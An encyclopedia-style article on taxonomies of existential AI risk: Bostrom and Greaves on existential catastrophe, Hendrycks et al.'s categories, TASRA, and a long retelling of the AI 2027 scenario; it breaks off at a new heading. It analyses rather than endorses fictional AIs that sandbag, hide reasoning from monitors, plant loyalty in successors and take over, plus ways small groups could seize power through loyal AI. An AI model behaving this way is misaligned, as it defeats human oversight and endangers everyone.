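# Taxonomies of existential risk from advanced AI and their use of the AI 2027 scenario

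## Existential risk, taxonomies and scenario forecasts

An existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Nobody has observed such an event, so researchers work from descriptions of how one might happen. Some build taxonomies, which sort the possible routes to disaster into named classes. Others describe a single route in detail, with dates. Since April 2025, people who build taxonomies have been able to draw on AI 2027, a detailed prediction of the next few years of AI development by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues.

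### Existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is the event itself, and an existential risk is the possibility of that event. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Existential Risks* (2002) described an outcome that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Three kinds of disaster need separating:

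- Extinction. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, tell a story in which robots come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace crops because they pay better, and the remaining humans die of hunger and other side effects.
- Permanent disempowerment. Humans live on, but AI systems run the economy and the governments, and people can neither overrule them nor ever win the power back.
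- Recoverable catastrophe. Bostrom's example is a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade. It would be horrible, but humanity could eventually recover, so Bostrom counts it among the "endurable" risks.

Duration alone can determine whether something is an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world. This is an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives, but on its first day the regime could look exactly like Bostrom's ten-year Reich.

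Greaves identifies problems with defining an existential catastrophe by its outcome, as an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Someone who lives through a takeover cannot know for certain that it was an existential catastrophe, since the regime might yet fall. The definition also includes some odd cases. If helping a stranger across the road changes who is later born, and one of those people founds a permanent dictatorship a century later, then the help was an existential catastrophe. The alternative is to define an existential catastrophe by how much an event lowers the expected value of humanity's future, which is the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. On that definition, a takeover that seems almost sure to last counts at once, even if it collapses fifty years later. The choice matters for classifying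 stories about AI because many of them stop soon after the machines take over.

Humanity will eventually die out, if only with the heat death of the universe, so Greaves specifies *premature* extinction. She also argues that if another intelligent and sentient kind of being, including AI, replaced *Homo sapiens*, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Writers on AI risk generally use the simpler wording and treat human extinction as the outcome to avoid.

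### What a taxonomy is

A taxonomy needs a principle of division, a question whose answer places each case in a class. Frické's *Logical division* reviews the rules for this that logic handbooks used to teach. Two of them serve as tests. The classes should be exhaustive, so that every case falls into at least one, and mutually exclusive, so that no case falls into more than one. Another rule protects exclusivity by allowing only one principle at each step. Frické gives the example of a British classification that breaks this rule by dividing learners into teenagers, adults, older people, parents and housewives. It mixes age, family and occupation, so a housewife with children belongs in at least three of the five classes. A list of AI dangers consisting of "misuse, accidents, sudden takeovers" would have the same fault, since a takeover can be both sudden and accidental.

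Deaths caused by AI systems can be divided into those that someone intended and those that no one intended. Every death falls into exactly one of these classes, because the second is the negation of the first. Any division into "A" and "not A" passes the two tests for the same reason.

The hard part is then to define A. A patient who dies because a dosing program misread a chart is an unintended death, and a man whom a soldier targets with an armed drone is an intended one. A passer-by killed by the same drone is harder to classify. Critch and Tsimerman, who sort cases of omnicide (the killing of all or almost all humans), face this problem on a larger scale and borrow a rule from the law of homicide. If someone meant to kill only some people and almost everyone died as a result, they count the whole event as intentional. The classification also depends on who counts as "anyone". Critch and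 Tsimerman allow that an AI system can itself intend to kill. A reader who thinks machines cannot intend anything would have to reclassify every such case as unintended.

The next step might be to divide the intended deaths by whether a state, a company, an individual or an AI system intended them. These classes are not logically exclusive, because a company and a state may plan a killing together. Critch and Tsimerman therefore put each case in the first class on their list that fits it. This makes the classes exclusive, but the size of each then depends partly on the order of the list.

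In *Classification*, Hjørland cites the methodologist Alberto Marradi, who defines a taxonomy as the result of applying several principles one after another. The order of those principles also matters, because asking about intent and then about the actor gives different classes from asking about the actor first. Hjørland also notes that "taxonomy" has no single agreed meaning, and that only some theories of classification require classes to be exclusive and exhaustive.

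A taxonomy can pass both tests without being useful, for example by dividing AI-caused deaths according to whether they happen on a weekday. A taxonomy with some overlap may be more useful if its classes require different precautions.

### Stories, forecasts and probabilities

Illustrative stories, scenario forecasts and probability estimates differ in how they would describe a hypothetical AI system copying itself to servers outside its developer's control. In an illustrative story, the author would explain how the system got out. In a scenario forecast, the author might date the escape to March 2028, after a series of earlier dated steps, and offer the sequence as a prediction to check. A probability estimate might put the chance of such an escape before 2031 at 12 percent without explaining how it would happen.

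An illustrative story fails if one of its steps could not happen or does not follow from the one before. A scenario forecast can fail in the same ways, and also if an event does not happen by the predicted date. A single outcome can hardly refute a probability estimate of 12 percent. Judging the estimator requires many estimates and a check on whether events given a 12 percent chance happen about 12 percent of the time.

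Climate research distinguishes scenarios from forecasts more sharply. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines a scenario as a coherent, internally consistent and plausible description of a possible future. It describes scenarios as "alternative images without ascribed likelihoods" and forecasts as indicating the outcomes considered most likely. The IPCC's *Definitions and Role of Scenarios* treats a description of the future as a forecast once someone brands it "most likely". "Scenario forecast" is nearly a contradiction in this usage, but it suits a work like AI 2027, which its authors wrote as a scenario and meant as a prediction.

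AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, a page that the research group last changed in July 2024, gives both a risk estimate and a set of scenarios. The estimate comes from the group's own survey, in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction from human-level AI at 5 to 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. The scenarios are of four types: AI agents with bad goals take control of the future, AI empowers people with bad aims, new destructive powers cause an accident that nobody wanted, or AI intensifies harmful competition. The estimate is not divided among the four types and does not depend on any one of them being possible. One of the general counterarguments AI Impacts lists is a shortage of concrete scenarios that seem plausible and realistic. AI 2027, published nine months after the page's last change, is a very concrete scenario,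 which may or may not be plausible.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly divides methods into two groups. The first includes expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and trend extrapolation. The second includes scenario planning, simulations and structured speculation, which the review takes to include science fiction. The argument for these narrative methods is that they help people think about breaks from trend, which extrapolation handles badly. The evidence is that fiction explored cyberspace, ubiquitous social media and the attention economy before they existed. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it leaves out the many science fiction inventions that never arrived.

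### Categories with stories before AI 2027

Writers on AI risk were pairing categories of risk with stories well before AI 2027. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) is an early example, now mainly of historical interest. It divides the dangers into four categories by type of cause and includes at least one story for each. The three worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and wrote the paper soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.

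*Malicious use* covers intentional causes. In the story, a biotechnology startup shares an AI model for bioengineering with approved researchers, and within weeks the full model leaks onto the internet. An extremist group that has tried for years to make a deadly virus but lacked the expertise gets a design and step-by-step instructions from it. The virus spreads silently for months and kills millions.

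*AI race* covers structural causes, meaning competition that pushes people into risks none of them wants. In one of its two stories, military leaders fear a surprise attack too fast for humans to answer, so they give AI systems the power to retaliate. One system mistakenly detects an attack and strikes, the other side's systems strike back, and the war is over before anyone understands how it began. In the other story, companies automate to keep up with their rivals, and people keep copying the AI systems that perform best, unintentionally spreading traits such as deception and self-preservation. Humans lose the skills to run their own affairs, and AI systems eventually displace them as the dominant species.

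*Organizational risks* covers accidents. In its scenario, a chief risk officer warns that the company's safeguards against hacking are too weak for its next model. The other executives overrule the officer, and when a hacker's attack on a bank fails, they take the failure as proof that there is no problem. The officer resigns but cannot speak out because of a non-disparagement agreement. Terrorists later use a new model to steal nuclear and biological secrets from governments.

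*Rogue AIs* covers causes internal to the AI system. In one scenario, a company trains its system until it passes every safety test, but the system has only learned to pass tests while keeping a goal of self-preservation. It behaves well until so many people depend on it that shutting it down would be extremely disruptive, then secures its hardware and turns to goals that harm people.

Hendrycks and colleagues present these five stories as hypothetical, to help readers picture the processes. They kept the bioterrorism story vague to avoid inspiring imitators, and none of the stories has a date. Their one claim about likelihood concerns a category of risk rather than a particular story. They think that if an existential catastrophe happens, the most likely cause would be people failing to cooperate and letting AI races continue. The two race stories illustrate how this could happen but don't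 make it more probable.

The four categories overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a race that leads a company to save money on information security. The resulting leak puts the system into the hands of someone malicious. In their stories, the bioterrorists depend on a startup's leak, and the executives who overrule the risk officer excuse themselves by pointing out that competitors have done much less. The overlap matters little for the paper's practical purpose, since each category comes with its own remedies, among them biosecurity, international agreements, outside audits and technical research on control. But anyone who gave each category a probability and added up the four would count some disasters twice.

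The stories also differ in how severe their endings are. Only the one about the automated economy clearly ends with humans permanently losing control. The virus kills millions, but humanity could survive that. The story of the careless company ends with the theft, before anyone has died. So a story can illustrate a category of existential risk without describing an existential catastrophe.

### Four ways to use a scenario

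Someone who builds a taxonomy can put a ready-made scenario such as AI 2027 to four uses.

The simplest way for a taxonomy to use AI 2027 is to list it. Critch and Tsimerman include it as one of six entries under related work. They describe it in one sentence as an attempt at a detailed prediction, with a decision point near the end of 2027 after which humanity may or may not go extinct. Their classes are based on who, if anyone, intended to kill, and would be the same without the entry.

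An author can also **retell** the AI 2027 scenario in shortened form to show what one class of disaster might look like, as Hendrycks and colleagues do with their stories. If the author leaves out the dates, the scenario becomes an illustration instead of a forecast, because readers can't check the prediction without them.

To compare many scenarios, a researcher can code them as data. The researcher fixes a set of questions in advance, such as who caused the disaster, how fast it happened and whether humans could have reversed it, and records the answers for each scenario. AI 2027 makes one row in the resulting table, or two if the researcher treats its alternative endings separately. The totals measure what people have imagined and written down, so if nine scenarios in ten have a sudden takeover, that may only mean that sudden takeovers make better stories.

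Finally, a researcher can **derive classes from the scenario** by finding the points where the story could have gone another way and using them to divide up possible futures. AI 2027 branches on whether developers slow down, and one could sort every possible future by that question. Of the four uses, this one depends most on the scenario. If the scenario omits a route to catastrophe, the taxonomy will be exhaustive only if the researcher adds a class for everything the story left out.

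## AI 2027: the scenario and how it was written

On 3 April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a scenario that gives dates for how AI might develop over the following years. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows one fictional American company as it automates its own research and loses track of its AI systems' goals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander.

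The story has a single plot until October 2027 and then splits into two endings. In the race ending, development continues quickly and AI systems kill almost everyone by 2030. In the slowdown ending, the company stops to fix its systems and humans stay in charge.

### From the first agents to the vote

AI 2027 calls its leading company OpenBrain, a fictional name chosen to avoid singling out a real company, and puts its competitors three to nine months behind. China's top developer is called DeepCent. In mid-2025, AI agents are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. By late 2025, OpenBrain is building the largest data centres in the world and concentrating on AI that can help with AI research, so that each system speeds up work on the next.

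AI 2027 measures this effect with a research multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

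| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best system | Research multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

In mid-2026 China has about 12 percent of the world's computing power for AI, and its best models are about six months behind. The government starts to nationalise AI research, and its intelligence agencies plan to steal an OpenBrain model. They expect to get only one chance, so they wait for something better than Agent-1. In February 2027 they steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model. The US president responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. From then on, anyone who wants OpenBrain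 to slow down has to explain why that would not give China the lead.

Agent-3 follows in March 2027. Earlier models had to write out their reasoning in words, but Agent-3 can pass its intermediate results back to itself as long lists of numbers, which carry far more information but which people cannot read. AI 2027 calls this "neuralese". OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Research goes only four times faster, because it also depends on things other than programming. By June most of OpenBrain's human researchers have nothing useful to add. In July the company announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI with the full range of human abilities, and releases a cheaper version of Agent-3 to the public.

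OpenBrain's safety team cannot set an AI system's goals directly or inspect them after training. It can only train the system on a written set of rules, the Spec, and watch how it behaves. Agent-3 flatters its users, covers up failures and sometimes invents data. These incidents become rarer during honesty training, either because Agent-3 has become more honest or because it has become better at lying.

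Agent-4, which arrives in September 2027, is misaligned in a more dangerous way. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where someone could check. As a result, its goals are to keep doing AI research and gain influence, and it treats the Spec as a nuisance. OpenBrain has put it to work on its successor, Agent-5, which Agent-4 plans to make loyal to itself.

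OpenBrain catches it, but the evidence is only circumstantial. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research tasks, as if they had been devoting part of their ability to doing those tasks badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover when its work gives no reason for them. DeepCent is two months behind when the safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3.

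In October a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to decide whether OpenBrain should go on using Agent-4. The committee votes 6–4 in favor in one ending and 6–4 against in the other.

### The race ending

The committee votes to continue. OpenBrain applies some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, and OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027. The older systems that monitor Agent-5 are either far less capable or on its side. China is now three months behind. Its leader, frightened by what Chinese safety researchers have told him, offers large concessions for a treaty to pause development. The US president turns the offer down because America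 is winning.

Agent-5 gains influence by giving excellent advice and trading favours rather than by revolting, and senior officials soon come to depend on it. AI 2027 describes December 2027, a month of booming growth and unusually friendly politics, as probably the last in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control. On the expected-value definition that Greaves discusses, the existential catastrophe happens around this time, two and a half years before the killing.

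In 2028 Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, both misaligned, each persuade their own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Both governments open special economic zones in which AI directs the construction of factories, and by the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries agree to stop the arms build-up and replace their AI systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. It is supposed to want both nations to flourish, but the two AI systems have designed it to serve themselves. By 2030 its factories need the land people live on, and in the middle of the year it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. It stores scans of human brains and spreads through the solar system.

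In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI risk, Lifland described the scenario's outcome as overdetermined once misaligned systems run everything and everyone defers to them. He said the weapon is just the mechanism the authors picked. The AI systems wait a long time before killing people, he explained, because they are in no hurry and want to be almost certain that they can survive without humans.

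### The slowdown ending

Here the committee votes to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate, so they have to write to each other in English. The company also brings in several dozen outside experts, who isolate older versions of Agent-4 and ask each one the same questions about its past research. The isolated versions can't coordinate their answers and contradict each other, so OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

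Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English. It is still misaligned, but people can read its thoughts, so it can't get far with a plot. The tradeoff is slower research, with a multiplier of 20 compared with the 70 that Agent-4 had reached.

The US government protects its lead by closing the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and selling most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 percent. Researchers learn which kinds of training instil the intended goals by reading Safer-1's thoughts, and in January 2028 they produce Safer-2, which is aligned. Safer-3 follows in February with a multiplier of 200, against 150 for DeepCent's system. Safer-4, in April, is a superintelligence. The argument that it is safe seems to hold up, but AI systems wrote most of it, and some researchers are refused the extra time they beg for.

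DeepCent never slowed down, and its system is misaligned. In July 2028 that system secretly offers Safer-4 a deal to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 accepts and reports the whole conversation to the White House. The public in both countries sees a peace treaty, under which the two governments gradually replace their countries' chips with new ones that can only run AI bound to enforce the treaty. Around 2030 pro-democracy protests in China turn into a bloodless coup, which the AI systems have planned for years. Countries join a world government under obvious American control, and people begin to settle the solar system.

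### How the authors wrote it

Kokotajlo had already tried the method on his own in *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a blog post of 6 August 2021. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given while writing 2023, and continued in the same way. He objected that most storytellers choose an ending first and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events run forwards. He meant to continue until the story reached extinction, utopia or something equally final, but stopped at 2026. In the scenario, chatbots in 2022 are fun but shallow, China and the United States use export controls and tariffs to fight over chips in 2024, and AI assistants become useful in 2026. By then, rival systems of censorship and propaganda have divided the internet into territories.

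AI 2027 presents this post as part of its authors' track record. More than a year before ChatGPT, the post predicted AI models that reason step by step in text, chip export controls and training runs costing $100 million. AI 2027 also admits that the post got many things wrong, and the successes listed here are the ones AI 2027 selected.

AI 2027 is the sequel, and Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it in the same forward direction. They began with the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, repeating this many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a form of wargame, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical work. Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined around mid-2024,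 Dean worked part-time on computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

Research supplements accompany the story. They cover computing power, the date of the first superhuman coder, the speed of progress after that date (the "takeoff"), the goals that AI systems might develop, and security. A superhuman coder is an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. It is natural to assume that the authors made these forecasts first and then wrote a story to match. Lifland told AXRP that this is true of only some of them:

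- The team did most of the computing forecast early and carried its numbers into the story.
- For AI goals, the authors listed several hypotheses and gave Agent-4 the one they thought most likely.
- The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of rewriting, so the authors changed little. The takeoff forecast helped them space out the milestones, but otherwise these two supplements mainly explain reasoning that was already in the story.

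The supplements on timelines and takeoff are therefore weak as independent support for the dates in the plot.

AI 2027 dates the superhuman coder by extrapolating a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this length by the time a skilled person would need. It had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months since 2024. According to a copy of the launch text posted by Manuel, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, the forecast starts with a task length of 30 minutes, the first doubling takes four months, and each further doubling is 15 percent easier. AI 2027 estimates that a superhuman coder would need a task length of a little over a year.

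Going from 30 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 12 doublings. At a constant four months each, they would take four years and end in spring 2029. If each doubling takes 15 percent less time than the one before, the total is

4 × (1 − 0.85¹²) / (1 − 0.85) ≈ 23 months.

Counted from April 2025, this ends in March 2027, the month Agent-3 appears. The assumption that the trend itself speeds up thus makes a difference of two years. The authors gave three reasons for this assumption: the trend had recently sped up, AI would do part of the research, and the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller for humans than from one-day to two-day tasks.

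Choosing the events was harder than extending a curve. An author who always writes down the most likely next event ends up with a future that is too calm. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month. The author leaves it out every month because it probably won't happen, but the chance that it happens at least once in three years is about two in three. The AI 2027 authors tried to correct for this, and Lifland thinks they should have gone further. They aimed to make the story as plausible as they could at that level of detail. On the main points, such as misalignment and the role of government, they wrote what they thought most likely, but they also filled in many details they considered improbable. Lifland recalled giving the AI systems' particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

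### Why there is a second ending

The authors wrote the race ending first. They weren't aiming for any particular outcome, and this one seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to the committee's vote and asked what would most likely lead to humans remaining in control instead. The slowdown ending is therefore a conditional forecast, their best guess about how things would go, assuming they go well.

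Lifland told AXRP that the authors included a second ending partly to show which decisions separate success from failure. He said they also worried that a single ending would make them look more certain of disaster than they were, and that they wanted to appeal to a wider range of readers.

In the successful ending of AI 2027, two or three months of slower work are enough to solve alignment. Its authors tried for a while to write an ending that would still go well if the work took much longer, but they couldn't find geopolitical events that would plausibly give OpenBrain the time. This is some evidence that a long pause is hard to reach from the scenario's situation in October 2027, with a stolen model and a rival two months behind. It is much weaker evidence about futures in which the theft never happens.

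Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that they are not recommending either ending. They prefer the vote for slowing down, but reject many other choices in that branch and call its technical assumptions optimistic. They published their own proposals in 2026 with a second scenario, AI 2040.

### What the authors claimed

AI 2027 states that its "goal is predictive accuracy." It presents its scenario as a best guess and invites readers to publish rival scenarios, so that people can judge years later who was right. The events up to the end of 2026 rest largely on extending existing trends. The forecast is less certain from 2027, when AI starts to speed up AI research and the trends themselves become hard to predict. In the scenario, AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming every human at every task in about a year. AI 2027 considers it plausible that this could happen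 up to five times faster or slower, so in ten weeks or in five years. It compares forecasting events after September 2027 to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

The title also says less than it seems to. In a note of November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that when they published the story, 2027 was their modal year for AGI and their medians were somewhat later. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the year by which the chance of the event reaches 50 percent. The two differ when a forecaster thinks that something may well happen soon but could also take much longer. Suppose that someone gives these chances for the arrival of AGI:

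| Year | Chance | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 25% | 35% |
| 2028 | 14% | 49% |
| 2029 | 11% | 60% |
| 2030 | 10% | 70% |
| Later, spread over many years | 30% | 100% |

A forecaster whose most likely year for AGI is 2027 and whose median is 2029 could honestly set a story in 2027 while thinking it 65 percent likely that AGI will not exist by the end of that year.

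The launch text that Manuel copied gives the authors' individual modes for the arrival of the superhuman coder as 2027 to 2028, and their medians as 2028 to 2030. The story has this system in March 2027, earlier than any author's median, partly because the project took so long. According to Lifland, 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but that median had moved later by the time of publication. The authors have revised their forecasts several times since then.

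### The two dangers

The AI Futures Project draws two warnings from the story. Superintelligent systems might develop goals that their makers never intended and take power from humanity. If the systems instead follow instructions, an individual or small group that controls them could seize total power.

The first danger, AI takeover, is central to the plot from April 2027, when the safety team realises that it cannot check Agent-3's goals. In September, Agent-4 begins a takeover plan by setting out to make its successor loyal to itself, and the plan succeeds in the race ending. The slowdown ending also involves this danger, because China's system is misaligned and betrays the country. Safer-4 is strong enough to bargain with that system, and most of humanity benefits from the deal.

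The second danger first appears in October 2027, when the White House worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful. It becomes central in the slowdown ending. In November 2027 the company leaders and officials in charge of the project realise that an aligned AI will follow orders, and that nobody has settled whose. Some of them fantasise about taking over the world. An appendix describes how they might do it:

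- A few executives could secretly train the AI systems to be loyal to them, and have those systems build equally loyal successors. Once the successors control the robots and drones, the executives control the army.
- A president or chief executive could openly claim the right to command the AI systems, and then order them to make the next generation secretly obedient.
- Someone already in power could use superintelligent political advice and deny it to competitors, until elections no longer matter.

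A dictator who took power in any of these ways would not need human soldiers or officials, who might refuse orders or change sides.

Nobody in the story tries it. Some of the people in a position to act have scruples, and others fear betrayal by their allies or the AI systems. Safer-1's readable thoughts also make the plan harder, because a method that exposes a system's hidden goals also exposes its hidden loyalties. As protection, the Oversight Committee then requires full-committee approval for changes to the Spec and lets all members read the logs of what the others ask the AI. In 2028 both presidential candidates get the same access to AI advice.

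The unelected committee still controls the world's most powerful technology. The authors expect that it will eventually have to give up this power or use it to end democracy, and they consider both plausible. If it ended democracy, it could probably keep its power indefinitely. The slowdown ending could then be an existential catastrophe too, even with humans in control and almost everyone alive.

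## Two taxonomies based on responsibility and intent

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has co-written two taxonomies that sort AI disasters by who was responsible and whether they intended the harm. The first covers harm to society in general and came out nearly two years before AI 2027, so it does not draw on the scenario. The second, from 2025, covers only omnicide and cites AI 2027 once.

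### Five questions about the creators

*TASRA* ("a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI"; Critch and Russell, 2023) aims to classify every way in which AI technology could harm a whole society. Most technical papers on the subject at the time dealt with a single misaligned system. Critch and Russell also wanted to cover harm from many systems interacting and from systems that do exactly what a malicious user wants.

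TASRA takes its method from fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to check that they have thought of every way a machine can fail. The engineer starts with the event to avoid and splits it into branches with a series of tests. If the possible results of each test cover every case, the ends of the branches do too. In TASRA, the event is AI technology causing harm on the scale of a society, and the tests are five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology.

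| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for creating it? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility | Go on |
| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected | Go on |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected | Go on |
| Did they intend to harm anyone? | Type 4: willful indifference | Go on |
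| Were they acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponization | Type 6: state weaponization |

Every case falls into exactly one type, as long as each question has a definite answer. The first question is the least conventional. Critch and Russell point out that an earlier taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy assumed that an AI system's creators share one intention, and so did not cover harm that arises between systems with different creators. Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. They describe Type 1 as a hedge in case the other five types miss something.

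The stories for Types 2 to 4 are mostly about ordinary products. In a Type 2 story, developers release a free chatbot that gives advice about stress. It did well in testing, but nobody tested it on whole groups of friends. More than half of people in their twenties start using it, and friends all get the same advice to take some distance from the sources of their stress. Many drop out of college or leave their jobs together. In a Type 3 story, an email assistant learns from how often people send the replies it suggests. People send more of these replies when the assistant has made them nervous about the recipient, so it learns to point out possible offence and recommend keeping small secrets. It takes years for everyone to notice this, and by then many people have become excessively distrustful.

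The Type 4 story has almost the same mechanism. A company's automated tests find that it gains users when they create problems for each other that only its products can solve. Some employees object, and one of them arranges an outside audit. The auditors find no clear evidence because nobody can interpret the testing system, and the company keeps growing. Unlike in the email assistant story, people in the company have been warned. A disaster in progress could therefore move from Type 3 to Type 4 as soon as an employee convinces management that the risk is serious and management carries on anyway.

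This makes sense in a taxonomy of responsibility, and the types call for different precautions. The makers of the email assistant needed a better way to measure whether it was helping people. The company in the Type 4 story needed compulsory audits and software that auditors could understand. For Type 5, Critch and Russell suggest cryptographic methods to stop criminals from removing the safety checks from a released program, and for Type 6 they propose AI tools to help states negotiate. But the type is little help in identifying which systems are dangerous, because identical software can appear under several types.

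The questions don't handle misuse well. Critch and Russell's example of Type 5, criminal weaponization, is software for delivery drones that someone repurposes so the drones carry explosives. The company that wrote the software didn't intend to harm anyone, so if "the creators" means the company, the answers can't lead to Type 5. They lead there only if a criminal who modifies the software counts as one of its creators.

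An AI takeover has no type of its own either, and the system's goals don't affect how it is classified. A takeover by a single company's misaligned system is Type 3 if the company expected the system to transform society and thought it was safe, and Type 4 if the company recognised a substantial risk and went ahead anyway. Executives who have signed a statement about extinction risk would find it hard to argue that their case was Type 3.

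*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database built from published frameworks of AI risk, includes TASRA. The best-known part of TASRA is probably a story about Type 1.

### The Production Web

The story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management assistants, which analyse a firm's cash flow and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct staff without their help. It spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives. One company adds an engineering version, which can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people.

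At first, productivity rises enormously, goods become cheaper, and the average quality of life improves in almost every country. Many people who lose their jobs get enough severance pay to retire. Some companies keep their human workers on principle but can't match the prices of their automated competitors. Eventually almost every company has either automated completely or shut down.

Automated companies in materials, real estate, construction, utilities and freight start trading with each other and with a new kind of manufacturer, whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs no input from companies outside it. Each company pursues some mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which its software learned by imitating human business leaders. The software stores this mixture in large networks of parameters that nobody can interpret.

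From here the web slowly becomes harmful, and no single moment is bad enough to make people act together. Governments try to audit the companies but find no records that a human could follow. Even the board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the companies' facilities are too secure to stop and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone, so less and less of what they do benefits humans. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen dwindle, and the climate deteriorates.

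Humanity then has to agree on when and how to physically shut down the web. In the best case it succeeds, but the shutdown causes decades of economic disruption, deprivation and possibly famine. In the worst case, humans and the companies go to war, or humanity dies out before it can organise a defence.

The story illustrates Type 1 because no unified group created the web. Each company bought software that its competitors were also buying, and none of them set out to build an economy without people. A company that sells to people has to keep them alive and reasonably content. Critch and Russell argue that this incentive disappears if automated companies can get everything they need from each other, and that nothing in the market replaces it. They compare humanity to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else, and then have to protect the trees to eat.

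Critch had already told the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a blog post of March 2021. The post contains four versions:

- In the original, software replaces managers first and engineers later.
- In the second version, software replaces engineers first.
- In the third, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.
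- In the fastest, automated organisations that trade in a digital currency win people over with free houses and food. Early in the second year they begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories.

All four versions end when the resources humans need to live have run out. Critch argues that competitive pressure leads to the same result regardless of who takes which step. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. If he is right, preventing the disaster would require weakening the competitive pressure, because aligning or shutting down one AI system or company would not be enough.

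The four versions are weak evidence that the process is robust. The same author wrote all of them and gave them the same ending, so they mainly show that he could rearrange the steps. The third version is stronger evidence because it includes a serious attempt at regulation, which fails because countries compete to attract business, as they do with taxation. When some people later appeal for a shutdown, governments can't carry it out without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

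A reader raised another objection under *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*, an October 2024 post in which Critch describes a similar process as "industrial dehumanization". An industry that can do without humans needs very advanced technology, and the reader argued that this technology would also give people and AI systems much faster ways to kill everyone, by accident or on purpose. Something else would then probably cause extinction before the slow process did. If the reader is right, the slow process is less likely but still possible. The objection is weaker if people guard well against the faster routes, because safeguards against weapons and rogue systems wouldn't prevent a shortage of farmland.

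### Five kinds of omnicide

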